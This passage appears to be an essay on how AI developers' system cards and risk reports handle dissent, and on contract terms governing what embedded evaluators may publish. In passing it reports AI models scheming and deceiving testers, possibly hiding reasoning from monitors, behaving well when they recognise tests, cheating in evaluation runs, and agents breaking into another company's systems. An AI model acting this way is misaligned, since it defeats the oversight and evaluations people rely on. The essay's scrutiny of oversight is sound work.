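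System cards have reported splits among a developer's own staff in much the same way. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that three of the 16 people surveyed had at first thought a replacement for an entry-level researcher was likely within three months, and two had thought it was already possible. In a separate report on the same model, Anthropic reported only "0 of 16 participants", which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) called somewhat overstated. The card for Claude Mythos Preview gave the unrevised split, but neither card explained the worrying answers.

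The Claude Opus 4 card of May 2025 included a blunter objection from outside the company. Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, advised against deploying an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version.

OpenAI disclosed a disagreement among its own testers the same month, though not in a system card and only after it had withdrawn the release in question, a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company wrote in a post that some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. It had released the update anyway because the formal tests and user trials looked good, and it now considered this the wrong call. Disclosing the testers' doubt before the release would have been more useful to readers.

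Anthropic went further than it has in its cards when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with a review signed by two Anthropic colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Unlike a survey count, a signed review identifies who examined the argument and lets them give their reasons.

### A minority statement

A minority statement presents the dissenter's own reasons next to the majority's conclusion. American intelligence agencies have included such statements in joint estimates for decades. The best-known example was careful and largely correct, but it had very little effect.

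In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise war, US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade if left unchecked. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire the means to build them. But it saw no compelling case that he had a comprehensive program, so it declined to predict when Iraq would have a weapon. It also agreed with Energy Department experts who thought that the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were poorly suited to enriching uranium.

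The agencies put the main dissent at the end of the summary and pointed to it in the opening paragraph. Another of the bureau's objections was much harder to find. The bureau considered claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but its objection appeared in an annex on the tubes, near the back of a document of about 90 pages. President Bush used the African claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. That July, White House officials said that neither he nor his national security adviser had read the entire estimate, including that passage.

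The agencies told the public less about their disagreements. In an unclassified version released the same month as the estimate, they wrote that most specialists thought the tubes were for enrichment but some thought they were for conventional weapons. They did not say which agencies disagreed, so readers could not know that the doubters included the government's main experts on enrichment. They also left out an Air Force dissent about Iraqi drones. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised both omissions in 2004.

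American inspectors later found no concerted effort by Iraq to restart its nuclear program after 1991, so the State Department's bureau had been right to doubt that there was one. But the bureau had shared the majority's mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Its dissent on the nuclear program deserved attention for the reasons it gave, not because dissenters are generally more perceptive.

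A 2004 law requires national intelligence estimates to include the alternative views of individual agencies, and 2007 standards require analysts to explain their uncertainty. The 2007 estimate on Iran stated a disagreement in the same paragraph as its main finding. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, but the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that this amounted to a halt of the whole program.

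A minority statement adds a paragraph to the developer's report and causes it some embarrassment. The dissenter risks more, because colleagues will usually know who wrote the statement. The State Department's analysts dissented as an agency with its own budget, whereas a tester may be dissenting alone from the people who set their salary. Negotiation can also weaken the statement considerably, or the report may include a rebuttal three times as long. To reduce these problems, the developer can let the dissenter write the statement, subject only to a word limit and a security check. It can also require every summary that includes the disputed conclusion to mention the dissent.

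### A separate outside review

An outside review can examine the whole argument at greater length than any company would give a minority statement, but it takes far more work. METR spent a month on its March 2026 review and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and its assessment that November drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews.

METR rates each main claim in a risk report on whether METR agrees with it, whether the reasoning supports it, and whether the developer has presented enough information. It grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR can therefore accept a conclusion and still call the argument for it weak. METR made no critical objections in its first three reviews, but it increasingly relied on evidence that was not in Anthropic's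 reports.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the report's evidence was strong enough to support this. Its main disagreement concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad aim might not be a complex task, because a model could learn in training to act on such an aim almost by instinct, without writing it down in the reasoning that humans monitor. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities.

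Anthropic first indicated that training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's objections fell from 17 minor and six significant in an earlier draft of its review to nine minor and three significant in the final one. That is a good result, but METR gave only the totals for the earlier draft, so readers cannot see everything that Anthropic fixed.

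METR was more open about this in March 2026, when it reviewed the Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6. It published one review of Anthropic's February 11 text and another of the March 3 revision, with a list of the objections it had dropped. The table compares METR's ratings of Anthropic's four key claims in the first review and in the second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Rating of the February text | Rating of the March text |
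|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agree, significant issues with the reasoning | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain, significant issues | Uncertain, significant issues |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and complex planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree, significant issues | Agree, significant issues |

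The revision resolved two significant and six minor objections but neither of METR's major ones. One was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave well for that reason. METR had also found 19 runs in its own tests in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. The other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do, apart from the staff survey.

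METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement in March does not show that Anthropic knew enough to release the model in February.

METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In May, it wrote in its summary that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR "would likely disagree" with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model. Without that evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some objections as critical.

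Some of the May objections went beyond the survey described in the previous section. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR answered that AI progress could become dangerously fast well before that point, for instance if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated early enough to give warning before other fields, such as biology, but wanted the company to argue this explicitly.

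The survey shows how much an outside reviewer depends on what the developer reveals. In March, METR raised only a minor objection to the "0 of 16" wording because it believed all five people with worrying answers had changed them. By May, it knew about the one who never directly answered, and it raised a significant objection to similar wording.

METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on March 25, and in April Anthropic published the unrevised survey answers about Mythos Preview. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the criticism contributed to the publication. In its updated May review, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscount and raises no issue with how the company presented its evidence. Anyone who reads only the summary of that version therefore gets a better impression than the uncorrected text deserved, so METR tells readers to use the original review.

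Dated corrections would help with this problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, opens with a changelog. According to an entry dated April 10, testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in two parts. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's review of the section on this risk, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was relatively lightweight and was based only on the internal version of the report. In response to Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made minor changes, mostly to wording, but did not change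 any conclusion.

METR had much greater access for its November review, and its disagreement was more serious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But the second matters a great deal to anyone checking whether Anthropic follows its own policy. It also supports METR's objection in May that a company could see a large speed-up before full automation.

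Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic's stock market filing five days after the review did not settle METR's point about the July models, because the filing was based on progress the company expected.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements among METR's staff about the evidence, but the team still concluded that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled. METR gave a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team warned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative.

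Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, was more definite. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This does not necessarily contradict the review, which covered the July models. But an outside evaluator that asks a developer to publish its internal disagreements should be willing to publish the reasons for its own.

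A developer that cites an outside review in a system card should quote the reviewer's most serious objection as well as the verdict. Quoting only the verdict is the simplest way to dilute a review. For example, "METR agrees that the risk is low" is a fair summary of METR's position in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, but it omits almost everything a critic would want to know.

### A list of open questions

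A list of open questions shows readers what evidence is missing, but not who believes what. It takes little effort to write and is easy for everyone to approve. It suits a disagreement that more research could settle, especially when nobody has to make a decision yet.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had about 100 expert contributors to its first edition, published in January 2025. The report states that some experts consider it implausible that humans could lose control of advanced AI, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. It does not name or count the experts in each group. A disclaimer adds that the report does not represent the views of any particular contributor. Both the first edition and the second, published in February 2026, also identify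 gaps in the evidence on each subject.

Attributing disagreement to unnamed experts is reasonable in a research survey that contributors from many countries must accept. If the survey named who held each view, governments might treat the experts they nominated as delegates and press them to defend their country's position. But "some experts" could mean two people or forty, and a reader deciding whether to trust a model's release needs to know whether the doubters include the people who tested it.

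Listing an objection as an open question in a system card can also make it look like a topic for later research. An evaluator's objection that the time limit was too short to justify releasing the model now might appear only as "Future work could examine longer time limits." To prevent this, the developer should state next to each question which conclusion depends on the answer and what it decided to do in the meantime.

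### Three versions of one conclusion

The seven-evaluator case ended with seven successes in 40 runs, against a threshold of one in five, and a decision to apply the stronger safeguards. The developer could report this in a single sentence:

> The model succeeded in fewer than one in five runs of our network takeover test, which is below our threshold, and we have added safeguards as a precaution.

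Every part of this is true, but a reader will assume that the result was clear and the safeguards were generous. The reader will not learn that a specialist found a flaw in the test, or that the chief safety officer acted because the result could not rule out a crossing.

A cautious editor might add a note of uncertainty:

> The model scored below our threshold in network takeover testing. Evaluators had different views on parts of the methodology, and some uncertainty remains. We have added safeguards as a precaution.

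This admits that people disagreed, but a reader can do nothing with the information. The "aspects" could be trivial. The editor can also claim to have disclosed the dissent, which makes this version harder to criticise than the first. A more useful version would read:

> The model succeeded in 7 of 40 runs. Our threshold is one in five, or 8 of 40. We think the model could still have crossed it, since a model that succeeds exactly one time in five would score 7 or lower about 44 percent of the time. At first the model succeeded in 4 runs. One of our seven evaluators, a network security specialist, found that nine failed runs had reached our two-hour limit while the model was still making progress. We repeated those nine with an eight-hour limit, and three succeeded. Because we repeated only failures, the repeats could not lower the count. Our head of cyber testing objected to changing the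 limit after seeing results. Before the repeats, the evaluators put the chance that the model had crossed the threshold at 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25 and 50 percent. The specialist gave the highest figure and argues that an attacker could pay for longer runs. We have applied the safeguards we require above the threshold. We have not yet decided what time limit future tests should use.

The third version includes a range, a short minority view and an open question, each attached to the result it affects. It also presents the head of testing as a dissenter with a reasonable point. A regulator who reads it could ask for the nine logs, and another laboratory could run its own test with an eight-hour limit from the start.

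This version is several times longer than the first and might attract a bad headline. It also identifies the specialist to everyone at the company, so the developer should ask for consent and let the specialist correct the description before publication. If the specialist refuses, the developer can write "one evaluator with relevant expertise" and keep most of the value. The detail about time limits gives little help to an attacker, but in a biological case the equivalent detail might be dangerous, and the developer would have to describe the objection in more general terms.

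### Whether published dissent confuses readers or invites posturing

There is some evidence that readers react badly to expert disagreement. In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on how people respond to scientific uncertainty and found that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects, for instance on trust, while error ranges and probabilities more often had neutral or positive effects. A developer that publishes a dissent may therefore look less reliable than a competitor whose evaluators disagreed just as much in private.

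Stating disagreement may lower readers' trust in a report, and it should when the evidence is weaker than a single conclusion suggests. The more serious danger is that readers will treat a lone objector and six colleagues as two equal sides. Giving the number of people on each side and their expertise reduces that danger, as does leaving out trivial objections. A system card doesn't need all 17 minor points from a draft review, but it should include any objection that, if correct, would change a conclusion or a decision.

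Posturing is harder to prevent. An evaluator could easily object to every release and then claim foresight when one goes wrong. A developer could publish a weak objection to look open while leaving a strong one unpublished. Institutions can also dissent out of self-interest. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Air Force, which was seeking more missiles of its own, dissented and put the number at about 50, when the true number was about four.

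The Air Force's dissent was badly wrong, but it gave a number and a date, so later evidence could show how wrong it was. Developers could require anyone whose dissent they publish to include a prediction or a test that would settle the matter. They could then publish the outcome for both the dissent and the majority's conclusion in the next risk report.

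## Contract terms that decide what outside evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator usually finds the weak points in a developer's argument through access to the developer's models, files and staff, which the developer grants only under a contract. The same contract governs what the evaluator can tell the public. Developers have started to give up veto power over the report, the most obvious way to suppress a disagreement, at least with some evaluators. But a developer without a veto can still influence which questions the evaluator studies, who answers them, what evidence is published, and when.

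### The agreements of 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test how it monitors its own agents, according to a Reuters article published by CNA.

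Two later announcements concern embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for a time with access to some internal systems and staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

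| Agreement | Approval before publication | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may disclose about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | None over the public report, but each company approved the use of its non-public information | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing independently |
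| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio), October | Required | Anything, because it can refuse approval | No separate right reported |
| Anthropic, second tier, October | Not required | Redactions allowed | May challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR), October | Not required | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | May challenge them publicly without revealing the text |
| OpenAI and Apollo, November | Apollo publishes its own conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | May explain how they affect its conclusions |
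| OpenAI with METR, Transluce and Goodfire, November | OpenAI said in October that it sought no approval over full texts | Confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models | Whether OpenAI made major redactions, under its stated practice |

### Scope and access

Contracts limit which disagreements evaluators can publish by limiting what they may study. Under OpenAI's November terms, METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run. In a footnote quoted by thezvi, OpenAI acknowledged that this was less expansive than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. If its researchers suspect that OpenAI mishandled an incident in another run, they can't investigate it under the current assessment. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a broader study of monitoring, but not on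 its scope.

A narrow scope can be sensible. Apollo's six people can probably test four specific claims in four months, and would learn less from a quick look at the whole company. But readers may mistake a narrow report for a general verdict. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could end favorably even if a staff evaluator had a good argument that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework.

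Limits on access can keep an evaluator from showing that a claim is false. Without the logs, an evaluator can only write that they were unable to check it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means, so an evaluator cannot easily use it to demand a particular set of logs.

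OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also withhold information that is not technically feasible to provide, or that would create security risks or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might be unfavorable.

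METR and Redwood first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a company that hosts AI models. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. To its credit, OpenAI let them return. Under a contract for a single visit, they would have had to draw conclusions from the incomplete records.

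Rules about redaction, and audits that check only redactions, don't cover evidence that the developer never put in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February 2026 risk report. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the underlying evidence.

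### Who may talk to the evaluators

In the invented case of the seven evaluators, an outsider who interviewed only the head of cyber testing would learn that the two-hour limit was in the test plan. They would need to talk to evaluator G to hear about the nine runs that were still making progress. A developer that chooses the interviewees can therefore keep an objection out of an outside report without editing the text.

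OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak with, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee worried about a manager's decision must then let the company know they want to talk to an outsider. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees may already have argued about the issue.

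OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list. This helps if the assessors already know whom to ask for. In many cases OpenAI can also approve or reject each member of the outside team, according to Mother Jones. Some vetting is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a developer could also use it to exclude a researcher known for harsh reports.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That makes it much easier for an evaluator to come across a disagreement by chance, but it does not guarantee that an employee can speak without their manager finding out. Reuters reported that developers had discussed having their own staff observe embedded teams, and the METR and Redwood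 researchers had an escort on site during the summer pilot. Escorts can protect secrets, but they would also deter most employees from criticising a manager.

### Approval, exit and delay

METR's agreements for the Frontier Risk Report gave the four companies no right to approve the public text, whereas some earlier arrangements required METR to submit evaluation reports for review and approval. Each company in the Frontier Risk Report still approved which of its non-public information METR could use, and until it gave that approval, the company could leave the project silently for any reason.

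A silent exit hides more than a redaction because it removes the company as well as the finding from the public report. If six companies joined such a project and the two with the worst private reports left, the public report would make the industry look safer than the evaluators found it, even if everything it said about the other four were accurate. METR disclosed the exit option, but readers cannot tell whether any company used it. A contract could let companies leave while requiring the evaluator to publish how many joined and how many finished.

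Anthropic has approval over reports by its first-tier evaluators, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. New evaluators may well make mistakes, but Anthropic could point those out with only a right to comment. The approval right also gives newcomers a reason to be agreeable. According to a second Reuters article on CNA, Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, so the review is partly a trial period.

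An evaluator with full freedom to publish can still publish too late, because an objection to a release loses most of its practical value once the model is in use. METR and Redwood finished their pilot at OpenAI on August 11 and published on October 22, 72 days later. Some of the delay may have been justified, since nobody should describe a security flaw before the company has had time to fix it. But OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, so by October it could say the findings were about an older version.

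For the Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It told them this was notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. A fixed review period lets a developer correct errors but not postpone the report indefinitely. If a flaw still needs fixing, the contract can allow a short extension for that passage alone.

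### Redactions and the right to mention them

The grounds for redaction matter most when a sentence contains both a finding and confidential information. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow, predefined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information more generally, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

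A ban on deleting text simply because it is embarrassing is worth having, but it may be hard to enforce, because almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential. Suppose an evaluator writes, "The monitor missed 14 of 50 attacks because it reads only the last page of each log." The developer could reasonably ask to remove the explanation, because it would help an attacker. If the developer removes the numbers as well, the public version becomes "The monitor missed some attacks," and readers can't tell how serious the problem is. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a deleted phrase belongs to a listed category, but it is much harder to establish that someone deleted it out of embarrassment.

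Readers can account for missing evidence only if they know it is missing. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

OpenAI told Reuters in October that its evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, which requires someone to decide what counts as major. METR made a similar judgment for the Frontier Risk Report, mentioning redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. Even if an evaluator is right that a detail is minor to its own conclusion, it may misjudge what another specialist would have learned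 from that detail.

METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing what was in them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a stronger right, called "meta-transparency," which lets Apollo explain how redactions affect both its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. METR's November study of the pace of work at Anthropic shows why such disclosure is useful. Because METR said how much evidence was missing, readers could treat what was published as a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the whole.

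### Payment and continued access

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units used to meter model use. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. A developer therefore can't easily threaten METR's income, but it can refuse METR further access.

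METR was unusually frank about how this affected the Frontier Risk Report. It wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies and that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Cutting weak claims is normal editing, but if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered the company, the report leans slightly in the companies' favor, and readers could not tell this from the text.

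METR and Redwood said they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents when they wrote the Hugging Face report. After feedback from OpenAI, they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone but stood by their findings. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a LessWrong reader argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control because it could redact text, limit future access or stop providing free tokens. This overstates OpenAI's control, since METR and Redwood also said that, apart from redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But a change of emphasis can matter a great deal to a dissenter, for example if it moves their objection from the summary to the back of the report.

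Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic's criteria include that evaluators should not own equity in it or depend on it financially. Its partner Accenture may meet these criteria, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that each company has committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards. A critical report could endanger a valuable partnership. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that the firm values its independence.

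*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) argued that METR could not be an effective check because Anthropic could revoke its authority at any time. The essay also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's findings, which answers part of the criticism. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The regulator decides how long an examiner stays, whereas METR is still at Anthropic by invitation.

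### One finding under two agreements

Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI provides an attestation (a formal statement confirming the information) or Apollo can establish the finding independently. The rule has a fair purpose, since employees may be misinformed or repeating gossip, and they might speak more freely if their words will not be published without confirmation.

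Suppose an engineer tells an embedded evaluator over lunch that the system for monitoring the company's agents was off for nine days in September because it was slowing down a training run. Nobody reviewed the logs afterwards. The developer is about to claim that its models did not try to subvert their safeguards during internal use that month. The evaluator thinks the claim has no support for those nine days.

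At Anthropic, the engineer can mention this to the METR team as they would to a colleague. METR has roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, so it can probably look for the gap in the monitoring records. Anthropic cannot veto a finding about its risks, incidents or practices. If the reason for the slowdown involves the model's architecture, Anthropic can have that detail removed. METR could then write:

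> Monitoring of internal agents was off for nine days in September, and we found no later review of the logs. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that models attempted no subversion that month. Anthropic removed our explanation of why monitoring was off. We think readers need the general reason to judge whether this could happen again.

METR might still lack some of the evidence. If lawyers had investigated the outage, their report could be privileged and therefore off limits. Even with the same evidence as METR, an evaluator in Anthropic's first tier would need Anthropic's approval to publish any of this.

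At OpenAI, the conversation may not happen if the engineer is not on the approved list. If it does happen, Apollo needs the monitoring records to establish the finding independently. If the nine days fall outside the agreed assessment period, or OpenAI withholds the records on security grounds, Apollo would have to ask for an attestation.

OpenAI could confirm the outage, in which case Apollo could publish the finding, subject to redaction. It could also show that the engineer was wrong and save Apollo from a mistake. But if OpenAI simply declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, perhaps like this:

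> OpenAI declined to attest to a statement relevant to whether models attempted subversion during internal use. We therefore cannot reach a conclusion on this claim for all of September.

This is much better than silence, because readers would learn that Apollo asked for something and did not get it. But they would not learn that monitoring was off, for how long, or that nobody checked the logs. Some might imagine a cover-up and others a dispute over wording. The terms thezvi quotes leave unclear how precisely Apollo may describe the missing statement. They include no deadline for OpenAI's answer, so a request made late in the four-month pilot could still be pending when the team leaves.

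Two additions to the contract would make a refusal more informative. The contract could count no answer within ten working days as a refusal, and it could let the evaluator publish the number of attestations requested, granted and declined. If OpenAI confirmed 19 statements and declined one, readers would have reason to ask about the one it declined, while 15 refusals out of 20 would show them that the attestation process was not working.

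### The September pledges and the November terms

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage SE Gyges quotes, he wanted them to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which did not cover how independent reviews should work.

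Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publications. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic said that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

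OpenAI's November terms give less than Altman promised. Employees can read Slack and don't usually need permission to talk to a colleague. The engagements are also short, at four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce, which hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027. No assessor is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, the first task in Amodei's description of the role.

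Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Former employees in a dispute with the company are not neutral, but outsiders have made the same criticism. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, called METR's scope extremely narrow, though he thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step.

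OpenAI responded that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. OpenAI's agreements include access to source code, training data and unreleased models, far more than a typical pre-release tester gets. But the lack of standards is a weak explanation for the staff list and the absence of Slack, since Anthropic had given METR roughly employee-level access a month earlier, when there were no standards either. Anthropic has so far given that access only to METR.

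In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on September 29, 2026, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted considerably less and described the pilot as a first step. That may have been a sensible compromise, because if Apollo had refused, the public would have had no report from it. It also shows how little an evaluator can insist on when the developer can choose someone else.

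### How far trade secrets justify the limits

Developers have a serious reason to restrict outside evaluators. METR works with several competing companies, and a researcher who learns how one of them trains its models will still know it when working with the next. Even an honest evaluator could reveal a valuable method by asking a rival an unusually well-informed question. Anthropic cites this risk of leaks as its reason for withholding model architecture, though it generally tries to share such details after internal approval if they are important enough. Some information could also help criminals, regardless of its commercial value.

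Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one, and systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information either time, but a developer could reasonably worry about what a more successful attack would expose.

Evaluators can reduce these risks without giving up the right to publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a small group inside METR can see. METR's team at Anthropic uses company hardware, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That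 would prevent some leaks, but there are few qualified evaluators, and the restriction would make it harder to notice that one company's safeguards are much weaker than another's.

These precautions protect secrets while the evaluators work. Publication is harder, because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be essential for judging risk. In most cases, a report can state its conclusion and omit the technical details. For example, it can say that a monitor was off for nine days without explaining how the monitor works. But METR's November study made a finding about the pace of Anthropic's progress, which was itself commercially sensitive. Redacting the evidence there is defensible if METR can still publish its conclusion and say how much of the supporting evidence is missing. A second evaluator could read the full text and state publicly whether the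 redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

### METR's October proposals

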